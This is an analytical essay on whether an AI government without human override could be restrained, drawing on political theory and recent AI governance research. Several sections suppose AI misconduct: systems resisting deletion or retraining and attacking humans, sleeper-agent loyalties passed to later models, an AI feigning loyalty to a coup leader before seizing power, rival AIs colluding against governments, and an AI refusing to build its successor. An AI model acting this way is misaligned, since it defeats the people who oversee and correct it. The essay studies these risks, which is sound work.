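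Hobbes held that the sovereign is not subject to the civil law, because whoever can make and repeal laws can repeal any law that troubles him. Setting a judge over the sovereign doesn't help, because a judge who can punish the sovereign is the new sovereign and needs a judge in turn, and so on without end. A statute against wrongful freezes would thus protect Marta only as long as the AI government kept applying it.

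James Madison saw the same difficulty but did not accept the conclusion. In *Federalist* 51 (1788), he wrote that a government must first be able to control the people and then be obliged to control itself. He thought elections were the main check on government but were not enough, so he also wanted to divide power among offices whose holders would have the means and personal motives to resist one another.

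This answers Hobbes by replacing his endless chain of judges with a circle of institutions that check one another. A court orders the treasury to release Marta's money. If an official refuses, the court can have the police jail her for contempt. Parliament can remove a corrupt judge, and voters can remove members of parliament. Nobody in the circle commands everyone else, so nobody is quite the sovereign Hobbes had in mind. Constitutional states therefore do bind themselves, if imperfectly, and it is too simple to say that every government, human or artificial, sets its own chance of punishment.

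Judges and voters depend on other people to enforce their decisions, and an AI government would replace many of those people. Salib and Goldstein assume that law has force because lawyers, judges, police and even soldiers enforce it by default, and because changing what millions of independent actors expect of one another is slow and difficult. An AI government would put one system in the place of the treasury official, the police officer and probably the inspector too. Judges and voters would remain, but they would have nobody to carry out their decisions.

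Giving each office its own copy of the system might not restore the checks between offices. Madison was counting on officials whose ambitions would conflict, but Salib and Goldstein note that copies of an AI that have identical goals and can coordinate are best thought of as a single decision-maker.

A defender of AI government could reply that a single source of force keeps people safe. In a well-run state, violence comes from a few known sources, under rules that ordinary people can learn, and those who follow the rules can expect not to be attacked. Even under unjust laws, this is very different from living among bandits, and an AI might apply the rules more evenly than any human police force. The same reasoning explains why states, not angry individuals, ought to enforce any worldwide ban on dangerous AI. Such a ban would have to hold everywhere, whereas an attack on one company or researcher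 would frighten many people without stopping the other companies.

This is a good argument for a monopoly of force, but only if someone can check it. State violence is predictable only while rulers keep to their own rules. Charles I, England's lawful king, raised taxes without Parliament's consent, which helped cause the war that alarmed Hobbes. An AI government could be predictable for thirty years and then change its rules overnight for every officer in the country.

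### Companies that outgrow the police

The bank in Marta's case is much weaker than the state, but future AI companies might not be. A post on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence argues that we will need AI to protect ourselves from AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers will need it to fix security holes before attackers find them, auditors will need it to detect fraud, and the police may need it to stop assassins who use drones.

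At the time of the post, the leading companies were within a few months of one another. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, that gap could become a vast difference in ability. The leader's system might then be too powerful for any other company's system or any human institution to contain. The police and the army would depend on one supplier. If its system secretly obeyed the chief executive, the government would be like a state run entirely by double agents. The company could also sell the government nothing and use its best system to develop its own weapons.

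Such a company would control the right-hand side of the deterrence condition, because it would supply the tools for detecting its own offences and could resist any penalty it disliked. If Marta's bank were in that position, it could treat her exactly as the AI treasury does. This is a strong reason not to be complacent about private companies, but the central argument still holds, because the company would have become dangerous by escaping outside law.

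*Planned Obsolescence* proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, so that nobody has an overwhelming system to themselves, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. A third party would check compliance with both requirements. These measures need to be in place early, while a state can still punish a company that refuses to let the inspector in. Another idea is to keep several companies at the same level, but according to the post, this would be hard to engineer and a closer race would leave less time for safety work.

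*AI Researchers Don't Understand the State*, a post aimed at people who work on AI, objects that scenarios like this one treat governments as passive. Even if a responsible company won the AI race, as many of these readers expect, a less careful rival could cause a catastrophe a month later unless the company stopped everyone else on Earth from building dangerous AI. That would require control of every government, and the post asks why governments would let that happen.

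The objection seems right for as long as companies need buildings and electricity that a government can seize, and employees it can arrest. Washington stopped buying from Anthropic over two contract terms, and it would presumably react more strongly to a threat to its own rule. But if states absorb the leading companies first, the most capable AI will belong to governments that also hold the monopoly of force. Human ministers could still hold the power to override it, at least at first, but they would no longer face a supplier that could refuse them, and Marta would no longer have a bank independent of the treasury.

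Competition also has drawbacks, especially for people who are not party to the bargain. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a company that shuts down an AI with unwanted goals keeps the benefit, but if the AI fights back, it may attack anyone it expects to side with the company, which could be everybody. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) warns that many AI agents pursuing their own goals would by default produce something like Hobbes's state of nature. It proposes an "AI Leviathan", a group of AIs that cooperate to restrain selfish ones, but concedes that this could lead to concentrated power, collusion or systemic failure.

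So competition without enforced rules won't protect Marta much, because the AI agents she chooses between can freely cheat or attack one another. An AI Leviathan might supply the missing rules, but if people could not overrule it, it would itself be close to an AI government.

### The narrow corridor

People therefore have reason to fear both a state that is too weak to police AI companies and a state that nobody can resist. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. A state outside the corridor is either an "absent Leviathan", too weak to keep order or protect rights, or a "despotic Leviathan", so strong that it suppresses society.

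*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to estimate how strong state and society have been in different countries over time. Britain and the United States end up inside the corridor. China leaves it after 1949 and Iran after 1979, as the state comes to dominate, while both state and society remain weak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The results match the classifications in Acemoglu and Robinson's book fairly closely, but this is weak confirmation because the models were probably trained on the book or on a good deal of text about it.

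In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply the theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or beats the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They think the corridor is narrow partly because state and society both keep trying to gain power, and partly because the right balance differs between countries, which makes institutions hard to copy. New technology can also upset the balance from outside. For example, when more people worked in manufacturing, mass protest became more likely and harder to suppress, which made democracy more likely. Democracies then adapted by introducing social security and collective bargaining. On this view, free institutions depend on conditions that can change, so their survival through industrialization doesn't guarantee that they will survive AGI.

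AGI could make the state too strong by making society more legible, a term from the political scientist James C. Scott. Governments can regulate only what they can measure, and AGI could let them monitor and predict what individuals do in real time. Officials would become more legible too. *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a Foundation for American Innovation essay series by Samuel Hammond, who co-wrote the AGI paper, describes a study in which the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso found that the US federal bureaucracy grew between 1817 and 1905 partly because railways and telegraph lines let politicians monitor distant officials. Closer monitoring can reduce corruption, but it also makes it harder for officials to quietly ignore cruel orders.

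AGI could also make the state too weak if it spreads through companies and private groups faster than through government. Hammond expects this especially in liberal countries, because their constitutions restrict the state more than they restrict private organisations. His example is a nearly perfect AI lie detector. The Fifth Amendment would stop the US government from forcing it on a defendant, but an employer might be able to use it on someone with only a secret recording of their face.

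In a later essay in the Foundation for American Innovation series, Hammond imagines what would happen if the US government hardly adapted. He takes ride-hailing apps as a small-scale precedent. In New York, taxis' share of taxi and ride-hailing trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, and regulation shifted from a public commission to the companies. In his scenario, AI arbitration replaces much of the court system, neighbourhoods buy their own surveillance drones, and by the 2040s some corporations are as powerful as today's states.

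Hammond sees some advantages in this, since private providers compete, care about their reputations and sign contracts, and people who dislike the terms can leave. But in his scenario, few people who can't afford private security leave their city, except to travel between secure zones. The right to leave does little for someone who would be robbed on the way to the next city, so here too, competition works only if somebody keeps order between the competitors.

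The two dangers may be connected. Hammond thinks that governments will be tempted by totalitarian measures once they realise that AI threatens their sovereignty. Handing power to an AI government might then look like a way to rescue a failing state. By Acemoglu and Robinson's classification, however, an AI government would be a despotic Leviathan even if it treated people well, because it would combine a very strong state with a society that cannot push back. Bullock and colleagues recommend that governments use AI but preserve meaningful human oversight. Their framework also points to a risk in opposing AI government, since opponents could weaken the state so much that nobody can police the companies.

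### Would legal rights give AIs a reason to keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein think that imposing legal duties and penalties on AI systems will not be enough, and that AIs will have a reason to keep the peace only if they also have rights.

The argument starts from the premise that AI systems are property, which the owner may alter or delete. A company with a system whose goals overlap with its own by 40% will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. A capable system that wants to achieve its present goals will have a reason to resist. Threatening to punish it would not deter it, because the worst available punishment is being shut down, which it already expects.

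They model the conflict as a game between AIs and humans. Attacking means trying to disable the other side permanently, which for humans includes shutting the AIs down or retraining them. The first number in each cell is what the AIs get and the second is what humans get.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

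If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Either way, the AIs get more by attacking, and the same is true for humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

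A right not to be deleted might seem to solve the problem. In the model, humans would exploit the AIs but treat them somewhat better, which moves 1,500 of the payoff from humans to AIs when only humans are aggressive. The AIs would obey, because they would get 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by rebelling. Humans would get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone.

Small changes in the payoffs can make this solution fail. If a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans have to give up at least 1,000 to stop the AIs from rebelling. Humans then have at most 2,999 left and would rather leave the AIs alone, but then the AIs do best by attacking. The AIs would also have reason to doubt a promise to give up so much, especially if humans feared that the AIs would be harder to defeat later.

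Salib and Goldstein therefore propose rights that benefit both sides: to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might supply a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court would hold both sides to the agreement. In the model, each trade is worth only 3 to each side, while a successful attack is worth 5,000. But an attack happens once, and trade can continue. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it would have gained from a successful attack.

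The model is less reassuring than it sounds. It doesn't account for people, and perhaps AIs, caring less about gains that are further in the future. Salib and Goldstein suggest that this would only increase the number of trades required, but it also limits how much trade can ever be worth. If a gain a year from now counts for 5% less than one today, one trade a day for ever is worth over 20,000, far more than the 1,000 gained by attacking. One trade a month is worth only about 700. Trade also doesn't remove the fear of a first strike. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so war remains a stable outcome even when peace would be better for everyone.

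Some evidence from human societies supports the proposal. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trade now see less violence between them. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. By one count, about twice as many studies link trade with peace as find the opposite. But this evidence comes from trade among people and nations, and it is unclear how much it would apply to a trading partner that might not need the other side.

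Humans would also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans might have something to sell even if AIs were better at everything. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she does better to pay an accountant $300 and spend that half-hour earning $500. An AI that was short of computer chips could likewise hire people to maintain its buildings and save its chips for more valuable work. If it was short of energy, the argument would fail, because people need energy too. Salib and Goldstein say that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

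### When one side is stronger than the court

Salib and Goldstein's scheme depends on a neutral court. They accept that a contract in which humans and AIs promised never to attack each other would be worthless, because after a successful attack there would be no court left and perhaps nobody to sue. Neither side can credibly promise not to capture the institutions that enforce contracts, so Salib and Goldstein rely on small bargains, in which the court is much stronger than whatever either party has at stake.

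The argument also covers only AIs of moderate power, which might win a fight with humanity but would take a real risk by starting one. It excludes AIs that could reliably overpower humanity, since these might neither need people nor have reason to fear them. Power here means intelligence and other abilities, but holding office can give an AI a similar advantage within one country. Even an AI no more intelligent than the ministers it replaced would command the police who were supposed to enforce its contracts.

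Governments that nobody could force to pay often repay their loans because they want to borrow again. An AI government might likewise keep its bargains with citizens, even without a court to enforce them, because it wants to deal with them again. But a government can also tax. If a citizen has no way to refuse, demanding something from her is cheaper than buying it.

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib extend the argument from AI rights to institutions in general. They argue that markets under democratic government are the best system, even for a far future with advanced AI and space settlements. In an interview with the research organisation Forethought, they presented this as a null hypothesis, a view to hold until someone shows that the usual arguments for markets and democracy no longer apply.

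Goldstein and Salib compare people who predict permanent catastrophe with Karl Marx, who correctly saw that industrialisation was pushing wages down and concentrating wealth but did not foresee that democracies would respond by building welfare states. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel once looked unassailable, and neither dominates its world market today. If AI companies become too powerful, democracies can break them up, as the United States did with Standard Oil. Goldstein and Salib add that liberal institutions may need radical changes, for instance to deal with AI voters who can copy themselves.

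This is a good argument against an AI government without override, which would have no rivals and no need to win elections, but it is weaker as reassurance about AI companies. Standard Oil had no army, and when the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911, it complied. Competition has served people well under conditions that included courts companies had to obey, the difficulty of getting many people to join a conspiracy and keep it secret, and the value of ordinary people as workers and customers. Advanced AI could weaken all of these at once. For example, if a company's AI also ran the police, the courts would have to rely on that company to enforce an order to break it up.

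Salib and Goldstein also argue that law can serve as a Schelling point, something that people converge on because each expects the others to do the same, even where nobody can guarantee enforcement. A colonel ordered to arrest the judges may refuse if the constitution forbids it, because he can guess that other colonels have read the same constitution and are wondering what he will do. This can restrain a ruler who has no legal superior, but only if the ruler needs people such as colonels to carry out its orders.

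## What restrains a human dictator, and would it restrain an AI?

Even a dictator who has abolished every court that could convict him needs army officers, clerks to run his ministries, workers to fund the government and informants to report plots. Any of these people may fail him, and he will eventually die. These weaknesses have often protected people when the law did not. An AI government that did all this work itself might have very few of them.

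### Soldiers who refuse

In March 1917, soldiers of the Volynsky regiment fired on demonstrators in Petrograd, then the Russian capital, and killed dozens. The next morning the same soldiers mutinied, shot their commanding officer and went to the neighbouring barracks to bring out other regiments. Tsar Nicholas II still had the legal right to command the army, but by nightfall tens of thousands of troops had changed sides, and he abdicated within the week.

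Rulers tend to fall when many soldiers refuse orders at about the same time. One person's refusal usually achieves less. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His army went in under other officers, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. A court martial later sent Xu to prison.

Soldiers can also restrain a ruler before he gives any order. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population its soldiers come from, because the army might overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else did. An army of conscripts therefore gives the conscripts' parents some protection. Armed robots don't come from any part of the population, so an AI that relied on them would not be restrained in this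 way.

Developers could train military AI to refuse unlawful orders, and it might do so more dependably than frightened young soldiers. It could then be a better safeguard against a human dictator than the soldiers it replaced. It would be much less of a safeguard against an AI government, because the same system, or close copies of it, would both give and receive the orders. Refusal would remain a restraint only if people, or machines the government did not control, kept enough of the weapons.

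### Officials who stall

Officials need less courage to disobey than soldiers do, because they can lose a file without openly refusing an order. On 19 March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's railways, bridges, factories and utilities before the Allies could reach them. This would have left Germans without the means to live. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, worked against the order, and many officers, party officials and factory managers delayed or ignored it. Speer later exaggerated his part, but much of what Hitler had ordered destroyed was still standing in May.

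Officials also stall for worse reasons, such as protecting themselves. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) describes Zero Trust, a Chinese system that compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. In 2019 local governments began to roll it back under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored, some of whom were probably thieves.

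Dictators have usually had to give up competence to get loyalty. A general who can win wars can also stage a coup, so rulers promote mediocre people who owe them their positions. The resulting state governs badly, which harms its subjects in a famine but helps them evade the secret police. Gunitsky explains that dictators can seemingly avoid this trade-off by using AI to watch their officials more closely or to replace them.

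An AI that governed alone would not face this trade-off unless its parts had conflicting aims. Its tax office would not take bribes, nor would it lose a file to protect a family that the government wanted to ruin.

### Why rulers bargained with their subjects

Most people are neither soldiers nor officials, and have had to bargain with what they produce. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that Europeans owe many of their present rights to the cost of war. A ruler who wanted to fight had to get men, money, grain and horses from his subjects, and they resisted. Crushing a tax revolt was expensive and left fewer people able to pay, so rulers often conceded something instead, such as an assembly that had to approve taxes or a court that heard complaints. As wars grew, rulers needed more people and conceded more. Tilly thought that rulers wanted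 armies, and that representative institutions were largely an unplanned by-product.

In 1297, for example, Edward I of England was fighting in Flanders and Scotland at once, and had seized wool and levied taxes to pay for both wars. Leading earls refused to cooperate. That autumn his government promised not to take such taxes again without the common assent of the realm. Edward later persuaded the pope to release him from the promise, but he and his successors still needed money and had to keep asking parliament for it.

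Tilly's account also explains why many people got nothing. In the Low Countries, where trade flourished, rulers had to negotiate with merchants who could move their money elsewhere. Russia had few merchants to borrow from, so the tsars won over the landlords by giving them control of the serfs. The Russian state needed the serfs' labour at least as much as a Dutch city needed its merchants' loans, but a serf could not legally leave the estate. People can bargain with a ruler when he needs something they can withhold.

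The economist Mancur Olson explained in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) why even a selfish ruler might treat people tolerably without any bargaining. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, since the next bandit will take whatever he leaves. A "stationary bandit", who settles down and keeps other thieves away, can take from the same people every year, so he does better to take only part of the harvest and leave them a reason to plant another. Olson's example was Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who suppressed other bandits while taxing the people himself, and most of them apparently preferred him to the roving bandits.

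Suppose people produce 100 units when the tax rate is 50%, but only 60 when it is 70%, because working hardly pays. The bandit collects 50 at the lower rate and 42 at the higher one, so greed alone makes him choose the lower. Greed can also lead him to build things that help people, even if he has no wish to help them. At a tax rate of 50%, for example, he gains from building a road that costs 10 units if it raises output by more than 20.

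Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI labour would remove the state's reasons for treating its citizens well. If AI systems did most of the work, they would also generate most of the tax revenue, and the state would gain less from educating people, keeping them healthy or leaving them free to invent things. It would also depend less on their cooperation. Today even tax collection relies mostly on voluntary compliance, and no state has the resources to force everyone. Taxing AI companies and paying everybody an income would keep people fed, but it would also give the government leverage over its citizens at a time when they were losing their leverage over it.

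Rentier states, which live on oil or similar income, are a partial precedent. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of soldiers and leading families and need less from everyone else. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil wealth tends to go with authoritarian rule. But in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

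A government that stops needing its citizens' taxes does not necessarily turn on them. But even the richest oil states have employed human police, clerks and soldiers, so their history shows only what happens when a government depends less on its citizens for taxes. Advanced AI could remove several forms of dependence at once.

### A toy model of misrule

The effect on revenue is easy to work out in a toy model. Suppose that a ruler takes a share *t* of everything the country produces, that people produce a share *h* of it, and that AI produces the rest. If misrule cuts people's output by a fraction *d*, the ruler loses

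*t* × *h* × *d*

as a share of total output. Let the ruler take half of output (*t* = 0.5), and let misrule cut people's output by 40% (*d* = 0.4), because they flee, strike or stop investing.

| Share that people produce (*h*) | Ruler's loss as a share of total output | Ruler's loss as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 1% | 2% |

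A ruler who would lose 40% of his revenue by behaving badly has a strong reason not to, but he could dismiss a 2% loss as ordinary variation. The same formula also applies to good government. If schools raise people's output by a fraction *d*, a ruler who gets half of output has much less reason to pay for schools when *h* is small.

The percentages make the change look a little larger than it is, though. Suppose the economy produces 100 units, all by human labour, and misrule reduces the ruler's revenue by 20. Then AI adds 1,900 units while people go on producing 100. They now account for 5% of output, but misrule still loses the ruler 20 units. If misrule would only save him 10 units in judges' salaries, he should still keep the judges. But he may now have more to gain from misrule. Taking people's farmland for power stations and data centres might raise his revenue by 2%, which was 1 unit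 when his revenue was 50 and is 20 when his revenue is 1,000. At 3% he would gain 30 units, more than the 20 he would lose, so he would be better off taking the land.

Workers who produce a small share of output can also have a lot of leverage. In August 1980, strikers at the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk won the right to form an independent trade union, which no communist government in the Soviet bloc had allowed before. About ten million Poles soon joined. The regime suppressed the union under martial law the following year, but it never got the economy working properly, and after more strikes in 1988 it agreed to negotiate. If an AI economy could not run without a few thousand electricians, a strike by them might stop nearly everything, even if their wages were a tiny share of output. They would have this leverage only until machines could do their work.

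Above all, the model leaves out rulers who do not seek revenue. The Khmer Rouge, pursuing an agrarian utopia, emptied Cambodia's cities in 1975 and wrecked the economy, and the expected loss of output did not stop them. An AI government might care about revenue only as a means to something else, or not at all. A system that wanted people to flourish would protect them even at *h* = 0, and one that wanted their land for something else might not be deterred even at *h* = 1. The model shows how much self-interest would restrain a ruler who wants money, and so how much of a second line of defence people would lose against an AI with bad intentions.

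### What the ruler doesn't know

People who fear a ruler hide their opinions from him, so he can't tell how many enemies he has. Nicolae Ceaușescu ruled Romania for 24 years and had one of the largest secret police forces in eastern Europe for a country of that size. On 21 December 1989 he addressed a mass rally in Bucharest, evidently expecting a friendly crowd, and people began to boo. The next day the army changed sides and he fled by helicopter. On Christmas Day a firing squad shot him and his wife.

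A dictator's ignorance can protect opponents, but it can also cause mass deaths. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials competed to report impossibly large harvests. The state took its share of grain based on these reports, and tens of millions of people starved. A ruler with accurate figures might have stopped sooner.

An AI government could probably learn more than Ceaușescu or Mao did about both harvests and enemies. It could read every mill's delivery records itself instead of relying on a frightened county secretary's totals. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state with advanced AI might also predict unrest and suppress it before it put any pressure on the government. Fewer people would die because of false reports, but a crowd like the one in Bucharest might never assemble.

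The system would not know everything. People would learn which words and purchases attracted attention and avoid them. If nobody could take their business elsewhere, the system would also lack some of the knowledge that markets reveal. But to resist the government, people with unrecorded grievances would have to organise and recruit, and each approach to a possible member would create another chance of detection.

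### Death and succession

Stalin died on 5 March 1953. Within a month his successors had announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners, and they had released the doctors he had accused of plotting to murder Soviet leaders. Nobody had been able to make Stalin do either. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, so the state of the economy probably didn't determine when they died. Economic growth changed noticeably after autocrats died, but not after democratic leaders did.

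However, a dictator's death seldom frees a country. *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) examined 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in about nine cases out of ten. The Soviet Union lasted 38 years after Stalin's death. A dictator's death mostly gives the next ruler a chance to drop policies that only the dictator wanted.

Software does not age, so an AI government with enough backups might never give anyone the chance to change rulers that a dictator's death provides. Olson's theory suggests that this could be good for its subjects. An autocrat who expects to lose power next year has reason to seize the farmers' tools as well as their harvest, since he won't be there for the next one. Olson thought this was why subjects might sincerely wish their king a long life. By the same reasoning, an AI that expects to govern for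 centuries should protect what its subjects need to keep producing.

But this works only if the ruler wants the harvest and needs the farmers to grow it. If neither is true, a long horizon just means a bad policy can last longer.

An AI government might also have a succession problem. It would probably need to update its software to keep up with foreign rivals, and a more capable version might have somewhat different goals. A human king usually has to accept that his heir will be a different person, but an AI could refuse to build its successor, or work hard to ensure that the successor agreed with it. If the successor did agree, the update would not bring the AI's subjects the relief that a new king sometimes does.

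### When a few people control the AI

With AI, a human ruler could escape most of these restraints while still giving the orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. It assumes AI that is far more capable than today's and better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. It identifies three risk factors.

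Institutional leaders could have an AI workforce that is loyal only to them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an international crisis leads a government to buy robot soldiers in a hurry. The developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, so in some situations the robots will follow an illegal order. Once the leader has taken power, he can use AI to replace the human allies who helped him. Earlier dictators could also purge their allies, but they had to replace them with other people.

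Second, AI systems could have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company might tell the AI systems that do its engineering to make the next generation loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on to later ones, including a system the army buys, and no human employee would need to know. Researchers have already deliberately built "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until a particular cue triggers a hidden behaviour.

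Third, a few people could have exclusive access to very powerful capabilities. They could use these capabilities to develop weapons without human engineers who might alert the press, or to hack into the army's existing robots. They might not need to control the whole army. Some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

None of these coups would by itself create an AI government in the sense used here, since a person could still overrule the system. But Forethought notes that the coup leader might be wrong to think the AI is loyal to him. An AI that was only pretending could help him into office and later take power for itself. By then he might have dismissed everyone who could have helped him resist.

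In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, Torges (2026) tries to quantify these dangers, looking beyond single states to control of humanity's future. He estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up able to choose civilisation's long-run direction, with nobody able to remove them. The estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. For someone who thinks there is only an even chance that both assumptions hold, the figure falls to about 12%, plus the chance that either assumption fails and a small group takes control anyway.

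More than half of the risk in Torges's estimate involves a head of government. One of his two largest routes, at 2–10%, is the leader of an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, for instance by stealing their models or investing more. The other is a democratic head of government joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes in which a company leader takes power alone add up to only about 8%, because the company would have to get past its own government, which can see the danger and has the means to act. Torges also includes a deal among the leaders of the most powerful states, a route that *AI-Enabled Coups* does not cover.

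These figures are mostly guesswork, as Torges more or less admits. He combined gut estimates with a simple model based on more gut estimates, and added up the midpoints of wide ranges. Most of the routes also depend on his guess that one country has about a 70% chance of gaining enough advantage to dominate the rest. That would be a big change. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country now earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns even 1%.

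Torges counts a group as in control if it sets the goals of the AI systems that govern and then steps back. A coup could therefore end in government by AI without human override.

### Engineers, chips and electricity

AI also creates new forms of dependence. Gunitsky, who developed the argument with the security expert Bruce Schneier, thinks that a dictator who replaces his officials with software will come to depend on the engineers who maintain it. Their work is too technical for him to check. They can decide which threats an alarm system reports, or delay a warning by a few hours while a rival marches on the capital. Gunitsky calls them "digital praetorians", after the guards of the Roman emperors, who got rid of Nero by abandoning him for somebody else.

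Russia's government seems to have noticed this dependence. When IT specialists began leaving the country after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the government tried to keep all of them, because it couldn't know which ones it would need. It offered them deferments from conscription, subsidised mortgages and tax breaks for their firms.

The engineers might not use their power for anyone else's benefit, just as the Praetorian Guard replaced bad emperors with other emperors and in 193 auctioned the throne. The engineers would also restrain an AI government only while it needed them, so the restraint would end if it learned to maintain itself. As long as they could slow it down or shut it off, it would not yet be free of human override. Gunitsky expects AI to need human staff for the foreseeable future, though he mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that it soon won't.

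Most governments also depend on foreigners for their AI. The Emirati programme relies partly on the large data centre that OpenAI is building in Abu Dhabi, which American companies will operate. In June 2026 a US export-control order barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched them off for everyone until the US government lifted the controls at the end of the month. A ministry that had given its work to those models would have needed another way to do it in the meantime.

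Chips are even harder to replace than models. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that Nvidia's products made up 83% of the market for AI chips by value in early 2026, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. A government run by AI would eventually have to replace worn-out chips. A government that rents its AI from abroad can lose it in an afternoon, but an embargo on chips works slowly because those already installed would keep running, perhaps for years.

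This restraint would be strongest on small states and weakest on whichever state or bloc controlled the supply, where the most powerful AI government would probably arise. It also lets foreign governments and companies intervene, and they may care more about contracts than about the people living under the system. Rulers have relied on foreigners before, hiring soldiers because they had no ties to the population. Gunitsky cites the Varangian Guard of the Byzantine emperors and the foreign battalion that Abu Dhabi hired in 2011 to put down internal revolts.

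An AI government would need electricity and spare parts. As long as people run the power stations, repair the cables and drive the lorries, they can stop it by going on strike, as Polish shipyard workers once did against the state that employed them. An AI government that foresaw this would have a reason to automate those jobs early.

### Have people already learned to govern superhuman agents?

Elsner (2024) makes a more hopeful argument in *The state as a model for AI control and alignment*, disputing the common assumption that superintelligence would be unprecedented. States already combine many minds to do things no individual could, and they already show some of the behaviour that worries AI researchers. Officials pursue aims that differ from those of the people they work for, which economists call a principal-agent problem. States with very different purposes all seek money and weapons,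 because these help with almost any purpose, a tendency AI researchers call instrumental convergence. People have had centuries to find ways of constraining such agents, and Elsner suggests that checks and balances could also constrain artificial ones.

The comparison suggests that something weaker than a superhuman agent might be able to control it. No citizen understands everything a modern state does, yet citizens sometimes replace the government. But they depend on other people to carry out their decisions, as do the judges and voters in Madison's scheme.

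Elsner recognises this difficulty. He also draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea of legitimacy, and warns that computing could destabilise the international order by reducing the number of people who take part in a state's decisions. Arendt held in *On Violence* (1970) that even tyrants need people who support them, because a man with a gun can't guard everyone. The exception she named was robot soldiers, which she thought might let one man destroy whomever he pleased at the push of a button. An AI government is close to that exception, but it wouldn't need a human to push the button.

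Designers could try to restore the missing disagreement by giving the army, the courts and the tax office AI systems with different developers and different goals. This ought to work better than using copies of one system, but it might still fail. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra 2026) considers a case in which AI runs both the American and the Chinese armed forces and neither system shares its own government's goals. Even if the two systems had different goals, they might cooperate to disempower both governments and divide the gains. If the AI systems of rival armies could make such a deal, so could those of a court and a tax office. Separate systems are therefore a useful restraint only if at least one of them would rather side with people than with the other systems.

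Citizens could also have AI of their own. In *AI and democracy*, the economist Page (2026) imagines AI agents that check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' own past statements. Few voters now have the time and expertise to do this. Making it easier could improve how an elected government behaves, because voters can act on what they learn. Under an AI government without human override, people could not use even a perfectly accurate list of its broken promises to vote it out, although the list might persuade some of them not to cooperate.

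### Would a human dictator with AI be worse?

If neither needed human helpers, a human ruler would not obviously be preferable to an AI. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, compares a person who uses AI to take over the world with an AI that takes over for itself in *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which he presents as rough notes. He argues that the human could well be worse.

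Davidson's first reason is that people fall well short of their own moral standards, while developers deliberately train AI to meet them. Current models are more patient and less selfish than most people. Selfishness and cruelty were often advantageous during human evolution, and they still help many people in their careers. Developers can choose what an AI is rewarded for and monitor what it does and, to some extent, what it thinks.

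The second reason is that someone willing to seize the world is likely to be unusually ruthless or narcissistic. A human ruler may also want revenge or enjoy other people's suffering, as many have in the past, and this seems less likely in an AI. The last reason is that an AI ruler might handle very difficult problems better, although a human who listened to AI advice could get much of the same benefit.

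The politeness of current models is rather weak evidence of how an AI would behave in power. These models are talking to customers of a company that can retrain them, and most human assistants are also polite in their jobs. Davidson himself notes that future systems may get proportionately more training in completing economically valuable tasks and less in being honest and harmless.

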